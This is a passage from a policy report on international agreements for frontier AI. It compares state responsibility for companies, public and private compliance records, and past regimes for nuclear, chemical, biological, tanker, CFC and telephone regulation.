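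Article 8 covers private parties that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, when it declined to attribute the Contra rebels' abuses in Nicaragua to the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007. Under either test, general influence over a company is unlikely to be enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

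State ownership alone does not, in principle, make the home state responsible for what a company does, because the company is legally separate from the state (Baetens, 2021). Bekker (2023), in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, quoted a UN definition of state-owned enterprises as commercial entities in which a government has a controlling interest, which can be a significant minority holding. Baetens also raised the possibility that states could use such companies to get around their own obligations. The law partly guards against this, because tribunals can attribute a company's act to the state if the state used its shares to make the company do it.

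Canada's investment would therefore not make a training run by Cohere an act of Canada, and the shares that Chinese city funds hold in Zhipu would not make its runs acts of China. If a government used a special share to dictate how a developer trained a model, the training could count as an act of the state. Other states would have trouble proving this kind of control, because informal instructions like those Chinese officials give, or an improvised process like the one behind the restriction on Fable 5, may leave little evidence that an outsider can use. A government can therefore have great influence over a developer and still plausibly deny responsibility for what it does.

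### Due diligence and its limits

A state may be responsible for its own failure to act even when a company's conduct is not attributable to it. Its duty of due diligence requires it to take reasonable steps against harm done by private parties under its jurisdiction. The best-known case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and set controls on the smelter's emissions. In 1949 the International Court of Justice said more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

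The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a government that had passed a sensible law, inspected its developers and prosecuted offenders could meet the standard even if one company evaded all of this and caused serious harm. What counts as reasonable depends on how dangerous the activity is and what the state can do about it. Countries that host frontier developers would struggle to claim that they could not have known about the risks, since their own officials test models and warn about misuse. But a state bringing a claim would still have to show what the host government knew and which reasonable step it had failed to take.

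Due diligence is also an uncertain basis for rules on AI. Besides its articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2007) published draft articles on cross-border damage from hazardous activities. These would have states require authorisation for dangerous projects and notify neighbours at risk, which is close to the invented rule. But they apply to harm with physical causes, such as pollution or a burst dam, and do not clearly cover a model that helps someone break into foreign computers. Britain and Israel have doubted that customary law contains a specific duty of due diligence in cyberspace. A missed notice that led to no harm would also probably not breach any general duty.

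Treaties rarely place duties directly on companies, although negotiators might try this with AI developers to avoid these difficulties. States make treaties with one another, and a company usually cannot join one. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, cannot hear a case against a company. Governments also prefer to keep authority over their own companies rather than hand it to an international body. Even treaties that give companies duties mostly depend on national institutions. The 1969 convention on oil pollution, for example, makes shipowners liable for spills, but victims bring their claims in national courts. Seabed mining is a partial exception, because companies sign contracts with an international authority.

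A better solution is to word the state's own obligation carefully. The commission's articles mostly apply only where states haven't agreed on different rules for a particular subject. If the invented agreement required each state to ensure that no large run began in its territory without notice, a missed notice would put the state in breach regardless of who trained the model, and nobody would need to prove that the government had directed the company. States with many private developers would probably resist this wording and ask to promise only "reasonable measures", which would bring back the difficulties of due diligence.

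### The compromise over space companies

The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar disagreement in the 1960s. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should carry out activities in space. American companies were already involved. AT&T's communications satellite Telstar went into orbit that July, and in August Congress authorised a private corporation to run a satellite communications system. The US government rejected a ban on private activity, and the Soviet government did not want companies in space unless a state was responsible for them. The compromise appeared in a UN declaration in 1963 and became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

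Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The appropriate state must also authorise and continually supervise private activities. This responsibility goes further than ordinary due diligence, although lawyers disagree about how far. On the broad reading, a company's breach of the treaty counts as the state's own breach, even if officials supervised the company carefully. On a narrower reading, the state is responsible only for failing to authorise and supervise properly.

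Klyman and Piliero saw the treaty as a useful model for AI because it gives governments a reason to make companies behave responsibly. Adding an equivalent of Article VI to the invented rule would remove most arguments about control. A government that signed the agreement could not leave its developers alone and later say that a secret run was a private matter. It would have to create a licensing system to protect itself.

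A company can still get around its home regulator by using a foreign supplier. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to authorise four very small satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because it feared that others could not track them reliably. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The commission learned of the launch afterwards, and Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000. A developer that rented computing power abroad might be harder to catch, because rocket launches are very visible and take place at only a few sites.

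### Do public bodies comply better than companies?

Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argued in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that public bodies obey the law less readily than companies, even though they have no shareholders who profit when they cut corners. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the head of a public agency has to ask politicians for the money. A fine on a public agency also falls on the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the agency. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could not shut down the US Navy for breaking environmental law. Agencies also have allies in legislatures who can help them escape a rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over its plans for a dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

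Konisky and Teodoro tested the argument on two US laws that apply the same standards to public and private owners. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11% of them publicly owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them publicly owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, nearly 89% of them publicly owned. They compared public and private facilities, adjusting for factors such as size, past violations, state, year and the income of the surrounding county.

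| Law | Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Out of compliance in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| Clean Air Act | High-priority violation | About 20% more likely |
| Clean Air Act | Any punitive measure after a violation | No clear difference |
| Clean Air Act | Financial penalty after a violation | About 20% less likely |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Health violations | 14% more |
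| Safe Drinking Water Act | Monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Formal enforcement after a violation | About 3 percentage points less likely, but not statistically significant |

All but the last of these differences are relative, so they sound larger than they are. About 5% of the power plants and hospitals had a high-priority violation in a given year, so a 20% increase adds only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro looked at all types of facility under the Clean Air Act, public ones still did worse on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They thought this was because the larger group was so varied. An earlier study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference once other factors were equal, though Konisky and Teodoro considered its results broadly consistent with their own.

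The result on monitoring violations matters most for a rule requiring prior notice of training runs, because giving notice is also a reporting duty. Public owners did markedly worse on these violations. A utility may exceed a contamination limit because its river is dirty, but it usually misses a test or a report because of how its managers run it. However, the finding does not show that privatisation would fix the problem. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said privatisation "could be a solution" but also suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies.

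Research on US nuclear reactors, sometimes taken as further evidence for private ownership, examines sales by price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Most of the utilities were already private, so the research does not address whether private owners are safer than states. About half of US commercial reactors were sold after states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period, which helps to separate the effect of the sales from national trends. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

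Nuclear plants selling power at market prices had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure among workers, according to Hausman's (2014) summary for the London School of Economics. She explained that their owners lose a great deal of money when an accident shuts the plant, whereas a utility with regulated prices could recover more of its costs. The estimates were imprecise because accidents are rare, and nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. She also warned that the incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to shut a plant for good might skip repairs.

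Later work makes the improvement look less certain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the comparison to nearly all the world's nuclear plants, including some owned by governments, but studied reliability rather than safety. Benson found large gains from market reforms in the United States and Canada and modest or no gains elsewhere. Together, the studies give little support to the fear that profit-seeking owners made American reactors less safe, but they do not show that private owners are safer than states.

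### Weapons plants and power reactors

The United States has also run a nuclear industry in which the owner and the regulator were the same. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission produced nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated the safety of both. Congress split it up in 1974. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992) describes how one new agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over the development of nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became the safety regulator. The development agency also took over the weapons plants, most of which never needed an NRC licence. Companies such as DuPont and Rockwell ran many of these plants under contract, but the government owned them, set their production targets and wrote their safety rules.

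Secrecy made this conflict of interest worse. In December 1949 staff at Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret test of ways to detect Soviet plutonium plants. The public learned of it in 1986. In 1989 FBI agents and environmental investigators raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but the Department of Energy, which owned the plant and supervised the work, faced no criminal charge. Congress had created an independent safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. Cleaning up the old sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

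Civilian reactors have an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that regularly punishes operators and individuals. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions, its more serious kind, in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These totals include actions against other users of nuclear material. The fines are small. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 recorded 14 notices proposing penalties totaling $188,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in that much in under five hours. The NRC's power to keep a reactor shut matters more than its fines. An order to delay a training run or a release would probably also matter more to frontier developers than any fine a legislature was likely to approve.

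This comparison cannot prove that state ownership caused the damage at the weapons plants. The plants did dirtier work than power reactors, often with older technology and under pressure to produce bombs quickly. The NRC also licenses reactors that belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority and has proposed fines against it, so a federal regulator can punish a federal owner. The weapons plants lacked a regulator that had no stake in production and could stop it. A state that owned a frontier developer could create such a regulator, but it would have to let the regulator interrupt a project that the state's leaders considered vital to national security. A state that had a large shareholding in a developer, or a valuable military contract with one, would face a milder form of the same conflict.

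### From domestic regulators to treaties

The domestic studies are better evidence of why a state might break an agreement than of how often it would. Konisky and Teodoro's explanation fits treaties well. Other states cannot shut down a government that breaks the rules, sanctions often hurt people who had no part in the decision, and a powerful state can use its influence to have a rule changed or ignored. It can also withdraw from many treaties, while a city water utility cannot opt out of the Safe Drinking Water Act.

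The study's figures for utilities do not apply directly to states. Federal law binds a water utility without its consent, while states join treaties voluntarily and tend to accept obligations they already intend to keep, which should make their compliance record look better. States also have a reason to comply that utilities lack, since a government that hides its own training runs may stop receiving notice of its rival's. But the public facilities in the study were mostly local bodies with tight budgets, and inspectors could see their violations. A secret national AI programme would have more money, stronger motives and better means of concealment.

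The findings on private compliance apply more directly, because a treaty about company-owned AI would depend on domestic regulation. They suggest that an agency with real powers could make developers give notice at least as reliably as a public body would. But they come from industries in which inspectors had decades of experience and the government wanted the rules enforced. A government that thinks its leading developer is in a race with a foreign rival may prefer not to inspect it closely. Other states would then need their own way to check that the agreement is being kept, and if a company owns the AI, they would have to check the regulator as well as the developer.

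## How did earlier agreements treat technologies held by states and by companies?

Governments have had to check on one another's companies before. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, states agreed on rules for chemical plants, oil tankers and refrigerant factories, most of which were owned by private firms. Telephone networks were already under an international regime when they passed from states to companies. Writers on AI more often draw comparisons with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Several of those works identified the leading role of private industry in AI as a difference that limits the comparison.

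Hatz argued that the nuclear comparison can be useful without supplying a template, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, helps them identify policies that would fail, and makes drastic proposals easier to discuss. But she also noted the objection that nuclear history is a single case. We can't observe what would have happened if companies had controlled the bomb in the 1940s, so studying the effect of ownership requires comparison with other technologies.

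### Atomic energy

In January 1946, the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American policy on international control of atomic energy. The five consultants who wrote its report were their chairman, David Lilienthal, who headed the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and three business executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, they began by unanimously rejecting the most popular idea of the time, a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to every country.

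The consultants argued that a country with peaceful nuclear plants would always be close to a weapon, because producing material for power and producing it for bombs involve mostly the same steps. Inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine onwards. They would also have to know as much as the people running the plants, since they could not look for a device whose principle they had never heard of. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing gas through barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of auditing and policing.

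*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treated rivalry between nations as the most serious problem. As long as nations could lawfully run dangerous atomic plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would itself be a reason to cheat. The report extended this conclusion to plants run "by private organizations under their control", since private ownership would not reassure other nations if a government could direct what a plant did.

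The consultants therefore proposed that nations give up the dangerous plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, while nations and companies could still carry out research and other activities that the consultants considered safe. International ownership would have made inspection much simpler. Inspectors would not need to judge what a mine or an enrichment plant was for, because it would be a violation for anyone but the authority to run one. The authority would also do its own research, which would attract better staff, and it would spread its plants among countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

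The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added that no state should use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet government wanted to ban and destroy existing bombs first, while the Americans wanted to keep theirs until controls were working. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

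Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributed to the plan's failure. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, while Zaidi and Dafoe also blamed Cold War tension, secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics. On either account, the plan failed because the two sides could not agree on who would give up what, and when. Nobody tried international ownership, so the episode is poor evidence about whether it would have worked.

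Meanwhile, Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in the United States. A 1946 law gave the federal government sole ownership of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it. A 1954 law let companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government kept title to the fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership of that too.

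The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, came to rely on the kind of inspection the consultants had dismissed. It applies safeguards, which are accounts and inspections meant to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory, whether a ministry or a company holds it. The operator keeps the accounts, the national authority reports them, and inspectors check them using seals, cameras and samples. The agency has a few hundred inspectors worldwide.

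States could accept nuclear inspections partly because the inspections revealed little else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), pointed out that an inspector in a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about a country's conventional forces. Klyman and Piliero gave another reason. Power stations can run without the bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium separation that a weapon requires, so inspectors can watch for those activities. They overstated this distinction between civilian and military use, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and some countries separate plutonium for civilian fuel.

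In the best-known cases of concealment (Iraq before 1991, North Korea and Libya), the government itself ran the secret programme. Private engineers and traders were important suppliers, especially those in the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about most countries, which accepted inspectors and did not build bombs, but they were closer to the truth about the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to open their weapons plants to anyone.

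Western Europe adopted a form of common ownership in the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The treaty made the Community the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium outside military programmes, but a power company that lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it. The company therefore makes the decisions and bears the commercial risk. Anthropic's trust has the opposite arrangement, since it controls most of the board but has no claim on the profits.

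Euratom gets its influence from other clauses of the treaty, which would work just as well if the power companies owned their fuel. Its inspectors enter private plants directly, and the European Commission can punish a company without going through the company's government. The Commission can withdraw nuclear material from an offender or put the business under outside administration for up to four months, as it did to ANF Lingen, a German fuel manufacturer, in 1990.

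### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best single case for comparing how agreements treat states and companies because it covers both. States must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects commercial plants that handle chemicals a weapons maker could use. States declared 72,304 tonnes of weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). They finished destroying these stocks in 2023, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

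The convention reaches companies through national law. Each member must prohibit private individuals and companies from doing what the convention forbids to states, with criminal penalties for violations. Britain did this in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The responsible ministry must report to Parliament every year on declarations, inspections and licences, as in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Companies send their figures to a national authority, which passes them to the OPCW. OPCW (2025) counted 41 states that declared planned work with listed chemicals for that year, 39 of which submitted at least part of the declaration on time.

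The amount a plant must handle before inspectors can visit depends on the chemical. India's national authority, the NACWC, lists thresholds that range from 10 kilograms a year for the most tightly controlled entry in the Chemical Weapons Convention's second schedule to 200 tonnes for common industrial chemicals. The NACWC treats the inspectors' final reports as highly protected documents, which matters to companies that want to keep their processes from competitors.

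Chemical companies helped write these rules. From the late 1980s, trade associations in the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and firms opened their plants for trial inspections. The trials helped produce procedures for what inspectors may see and how they must protect that information. The companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they preferred one set of international rules to a patchwork of export controls. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American exporters stood to lose customers if the United States did not join. The main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, and the Senate did so in April 1997, days before it took effect.

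The OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024 and carried out its 500th in China, according to UNODA. Diplomat Magazine reported the 3,000th worldwide. Nearly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at 200 inspections a year the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years, although plants with more dangerous chemicals are inspected more often. Companies therefore face a modest chance of an OPCW inspection, in addition to any checks by their own governments. The inspections have not led to any publicly known discovery of a company making chemical weapons, which is encouraging but, given how rarely most plants are inspected, not strong evidence that no company is doing so.

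The worst known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention came from governments. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but its declaration left much out. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general told its members that 19 of 26 questions about the Syrian declarations remained unresolved, and that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) also describes a visit to a military base that January, where inspectors expected to find 75 undeclared gas cylinders. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. This happened under a new government that was cooperating with the inspectors and had promised to investigate.

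A chemical company that hid 75 cylinders would risk investigation by its own government's police, but the Assad government controlled the police, as well as the declarations and the sites. The OPCW could do little about this by itself. Its director-general said in the same speech that he had no authority to act on his own initiative over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan. Any member of the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

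### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but, as Klyman and Piliero noted, has no agency for inspections or enforcement. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a state organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Other members could not have learned much from Biopreparat's legal form, since the state had chosen it as a disguise.

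In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add verification. The chairman's draft, about 200 pages long by 2001, would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, their most secure laboratories and some production sites. An international body would have visited a selection of these and investigated suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the US government rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

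American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A company may spend years developing the organism that produces its medicine, and an inspector who took away a trace of it could give a competitor the whole process. Russian inspectors had also visited Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994, under a separate agreement between Russia, the United States and Britain, and those visits left American firms more wary of foreign inspectors.

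Commercial secrecy only partly explains the protocol's failure. European governments with large drug industries supported it. The US government also had its own secrets to protect. About six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running classified biological defence projects. The US also had some basis for doubting that the protocol would catch cheats. A fermenter that makes vaccine can make a weapon, a dangerous culture can grow from a tiny sample, and staff can sterilise the equipment before a visitor arrives. A chemical arsenal is harder to hide because it takes tonnes of material.

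Later attempts to add verification have made little progress. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby (CBW Magazine, 2025) thought the convention was unlikely to be strengthened soon. They argued that any future attempt would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, which is roughly what negotiators were considering in 2001.

### Oil from tankers

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its oil would fill some of its cargo tanks with seawater for stability and wash out the rest. About 0.4% of the cargo clung to the tanks, or 400 tons on an average tanker, and captains pumped the mixture of oil and water overboard before they reached port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) puts the total at a million tons a year or more, about twice what tanker accidents spilled. Most tankers belonged to oil companies or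 independent shipping firms.

One set of rules in the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, which states negotiated in the 1970s, limited how much oil a captain could discharge. Near coasts, the water had to show no visible oil. Elsewhere, a ship could release no more than 60 litres per mile, and its total for the voyage could not exceed one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. For the average tanker, the voyage limit meant discharging under 7 tons instead of 400.

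The other rules concerned equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 had to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never touched oil, and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older ships needed one or the other, depending on their age.

The industry preferred the discharge limits, which were cheaper to meet. According to Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Yet Mitchell found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries and the same industry over the same years, so neither private ownership nor the nature of the shipping business can explain the difference.

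Mitchell's explanation was that violations of the equipment rules were easier to detect, that owners feared the penalty, and that governments could enforce the rules through inspections they already carried out. A captain could break a discharge limit alone, at night and far from land. Patrol aircraft might see a slick, but for some violations only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could tell that a tanker arriving with clean tanks had dumped its oil, but those countries had little reason to look. An owner who wanted to avoid fitting ballast tanks, by contrast, needed a shipyard to build the illegal ship, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. Any port could then find the violation and detain the ship, which costs an owner far more than a typical fine.

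The potential saving of $17,000 also influenced captains less than it might have, because the recovered oil belonged to the owner of the cargo, who was often not the company that ran the ship. Oil companies supported the strict limit on total discharges partly because it would force independent shipowners to save oil they did not own.

The MARPOL convention exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. Each state promises only to ensure that these ships follow the rules as far as is reasonable and practicable.

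### Gases that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. At most a couple of dozen producers made nearly all of the world's supply. The Western producers were private companies, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the total. The Soviet and Chinese producers were state-owned.

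DuPont spent years fighting regulation of CFCs. In September 1986 it said it would support an international limit, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the science did not justify deeper cuts, but later that month the company promised to stop making CFCs.

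One explanation of this change is commercial. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, and DuPont had researched substitutes that it could sell for more. A ban in the United States alone would have driven customers to foreign rivals, but a worldwide ban would have forced all customers to buy substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. A competing explanation is that DuPont was responding to scientific evidence and legal risk. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 and had nothing ready for the main uses in 1986, but it faced a likely American ban and possible lawsuits. The announcement of March 1988 came nine days after a scientific panel led by NASA had linked measured ozone losses to CFCs.

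The timing supports the second account, at least for the decision to stop production. The two accounts are also compatible, since customers would buy expensive substitutes only if they expected governments to ban the cheap original. The prospect of substitutes helps to explain why DuPont did not keep fighting, but not why it decided to stop production when it did.

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report how much ozone-depleting gas their countries produce, import and export, and it sends no inspectors into factories. Members restrict trade in these gases with non-members, and a fund pays poorer countries to convert their industries. Scientists can check the reported totals independently because the gases collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and a later study traced much of the increase to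 eastern China. After China's government acted against illegal producers, emissions fell again.

Private ownership did not slow the phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Western companies had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996, while Russian producers continued until 2000 and stopped after foreign donors paid to close their factories. Russia's economy had collapsed in the meantime, so the delay is not good evidence that state ownership slowed the phase-out. Worldwide production of the gases that the protocol controls has fallen by about 99%.

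### Telephone networks

For most of the twentieth century a state monopoly ran the telephones in nearly every country outside North America, often as part of the post office. An international call passed between two monopolies, which treated it as a joint service and divided the revenue at an agreed price per minute. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865 for telegraphs, set the technical standards and recommended how to settle the accounts. The monopolies had little to verify, because both counted the minutes and neither wanted to undercut a partner it needed to complete its calls.

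This arrangement kept prices high and lasted for decades. It began to break down in 1984, when an American antitrust settlement split up AT&T and the British government sold just over half of British Telecom. Japan started to privatise its monopoly the next year, and the European Union opened most of its telephone markets in 1998. New competitors had no reason to protect the old prices and found ways to route calls to avoid them.

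A trade agreement replaced much of the old regime. In 1997, 69 governments made commitments on telecommunications in the World Trade Organization. Most also accepted principles requiring them to have a regulator separate from any telephone company and to make dominant companies connect their rivals on fair terms. Governments needed regulators once private companies, rather than ministries, ran the networks. The number of countries with a separate telecommunications regulator rose from about a dozen in 1990 to well over a hundred by the early 2000s.

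The new rules could make a state responsible for a private firm's prices. In 2004 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that Mexico had broken its commitments by letting Telmex, a company it had privatised in 1990, charge American carriers far more than the cost of completing their calls. The panel did not have to decide whether Telmex had acted for the state, because Mexico itself had promised to keep these charges in line with costs and its regulator had not done so. Mexico then changed its rules.

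The change in telephone companies' ownership during this period probably did not cause most of what followed. The old system needed a single operator in each country, and it failed when there were several. AT&T was a private company, but it had taken part in the old system for decades without disturbing it because it too was close to a monopoly. Some governments still hold large stakes in their telephone companies under the new rules.

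### Does ownership explain the results?

| Case | Main owners | Number of actors | What others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | States for weapons; states and companies for power | One nuclear-armed state in 1946, nine by 2026; hundreds of civilian sites | Accounts and movements of nuclear material | International ownership rejected; inspections widely accepted, but not in the great powers' weapons plants |
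| Chemical weapons | States for weapons; companies for industry | Eight declared stockpiles; nearly 5,000 inspectable plants | Declarations, stockpiles, plants | Declared weapons destroyed; Syria concealed part of its programme |
| Biological weapons | States for weapons; mostly companies for industry | Thousands of laboratories and plants | Almost nothing | Ban without verification; large secret Soviet programme |
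| Oil from tankers | Mostly companies | Thousands of ships, few shipyards and certifiers | Equipment easily; discharges rarely | Equipment rules obeyed far more than discharge limits |
| CFCs | Companies in the West, states elsewhere | A couple of dozen producers at most | Trade figures and the atmosphere | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Telephones | States, later mostly companies | One operator per country, later many | Minutes and prices | Stable cartel of monopolies, then competition under trade rules and national regulators |

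The six cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. The tanker rules are the most informative, because compliance with them differed greatly while the owners stayed the same. The chemical and biological industries were also both largely private, but governments got inspectors into only the chemical industry. The differences that mattered were how much an inspector could find and how much confidential information a visit would reveal.

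The concentration of a technology among a few actors is a weaker explanation for why agreements succeeded. It clearly helped with CFCs, since a few firms could end most of the world's production, and it sustained the old telephone regime. But negotiations over nuclear weapons failed in 1946, when only one country had them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was agreed even though it covers thousands of plants. Having few actors makes it easier to know whom to check and persuade, but it does not give them a reason to agree.

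Substitutes can make it easier for states and companies to give up a technology. DuPont had other gases to sell, and a shipping company with separate ballast tanks could do as much trade as before. Armies gave up poison gas more easily because they had other weapons they considered more useful. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to the atomic bomb in 1946 than to refrigerants in 1987. A developer told to delay its next model can keep selling the current one, but it has nothing to offer in place of the more capable system that a competitor might build.

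Ownership influenced the form of the rules more than their success. Agreements about companies needed national statutes, protection for trade secrets and a regulator with power over the firms. Industry also had a say in them, and it supported the chemical convention but opposed the biological protocol. State owners were more likely to exempt themselves from the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the recognised nuclear powers' arsenals, Euratom does not own military material, and MARPOL does not apply to naval ships. All of these exemptions protect military uses, so they may have more to do with armed forces than with state ownership. But a government that took over a frontier developer for national security reasons would probably want a similar exemption for it.

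The record on verification is less encouraging for AI. Vaynman and Volpe compared the main weapon technologies of the past 150 years and argued that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors would need close access to tell them apart. AI is also so widely used that such access would expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. The American drug companies made a similar complaint in 2001. This objection is strongest against rules about what a model can do or how an army uses it. A rule requiring notice of large training runs would need much less access, because an inspector could learn a good deal from a data centre's chips and electricity use without seeing the model.

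Several of the works that Hatz reviewed reached a similar conclusion from the nuclear record. Baker thought verification might become manageable if it focused on hardware, and Sastry and colleagues recommended controls on advanced chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Chips would then be like the tanker's ballast tanks, and the use of a finished model would be as hard to watch as a discharge at sea. Sastry and colleagues also noted that, unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and that others can copy a trained model once it is released, without any step comparable to enrichment.

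## Can one large market set the rules for everyone?

A government can influence developers abroad without a treaty if it controls something they want. The European Union controls access to about 450 million customers, and the United States claims legal authority over most of the chips that developers need for training. European market rules affect only organisations that sell in the EU, which include most frontier developers. Chip controls can also affect organisations that sell nothing, such as a government ministry developing its own AI.

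### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. No foreign government has to consent. She argued that the effect requires a large market, regulators able to enforce their rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, customers who cannot easily move out of the regulators' reach, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

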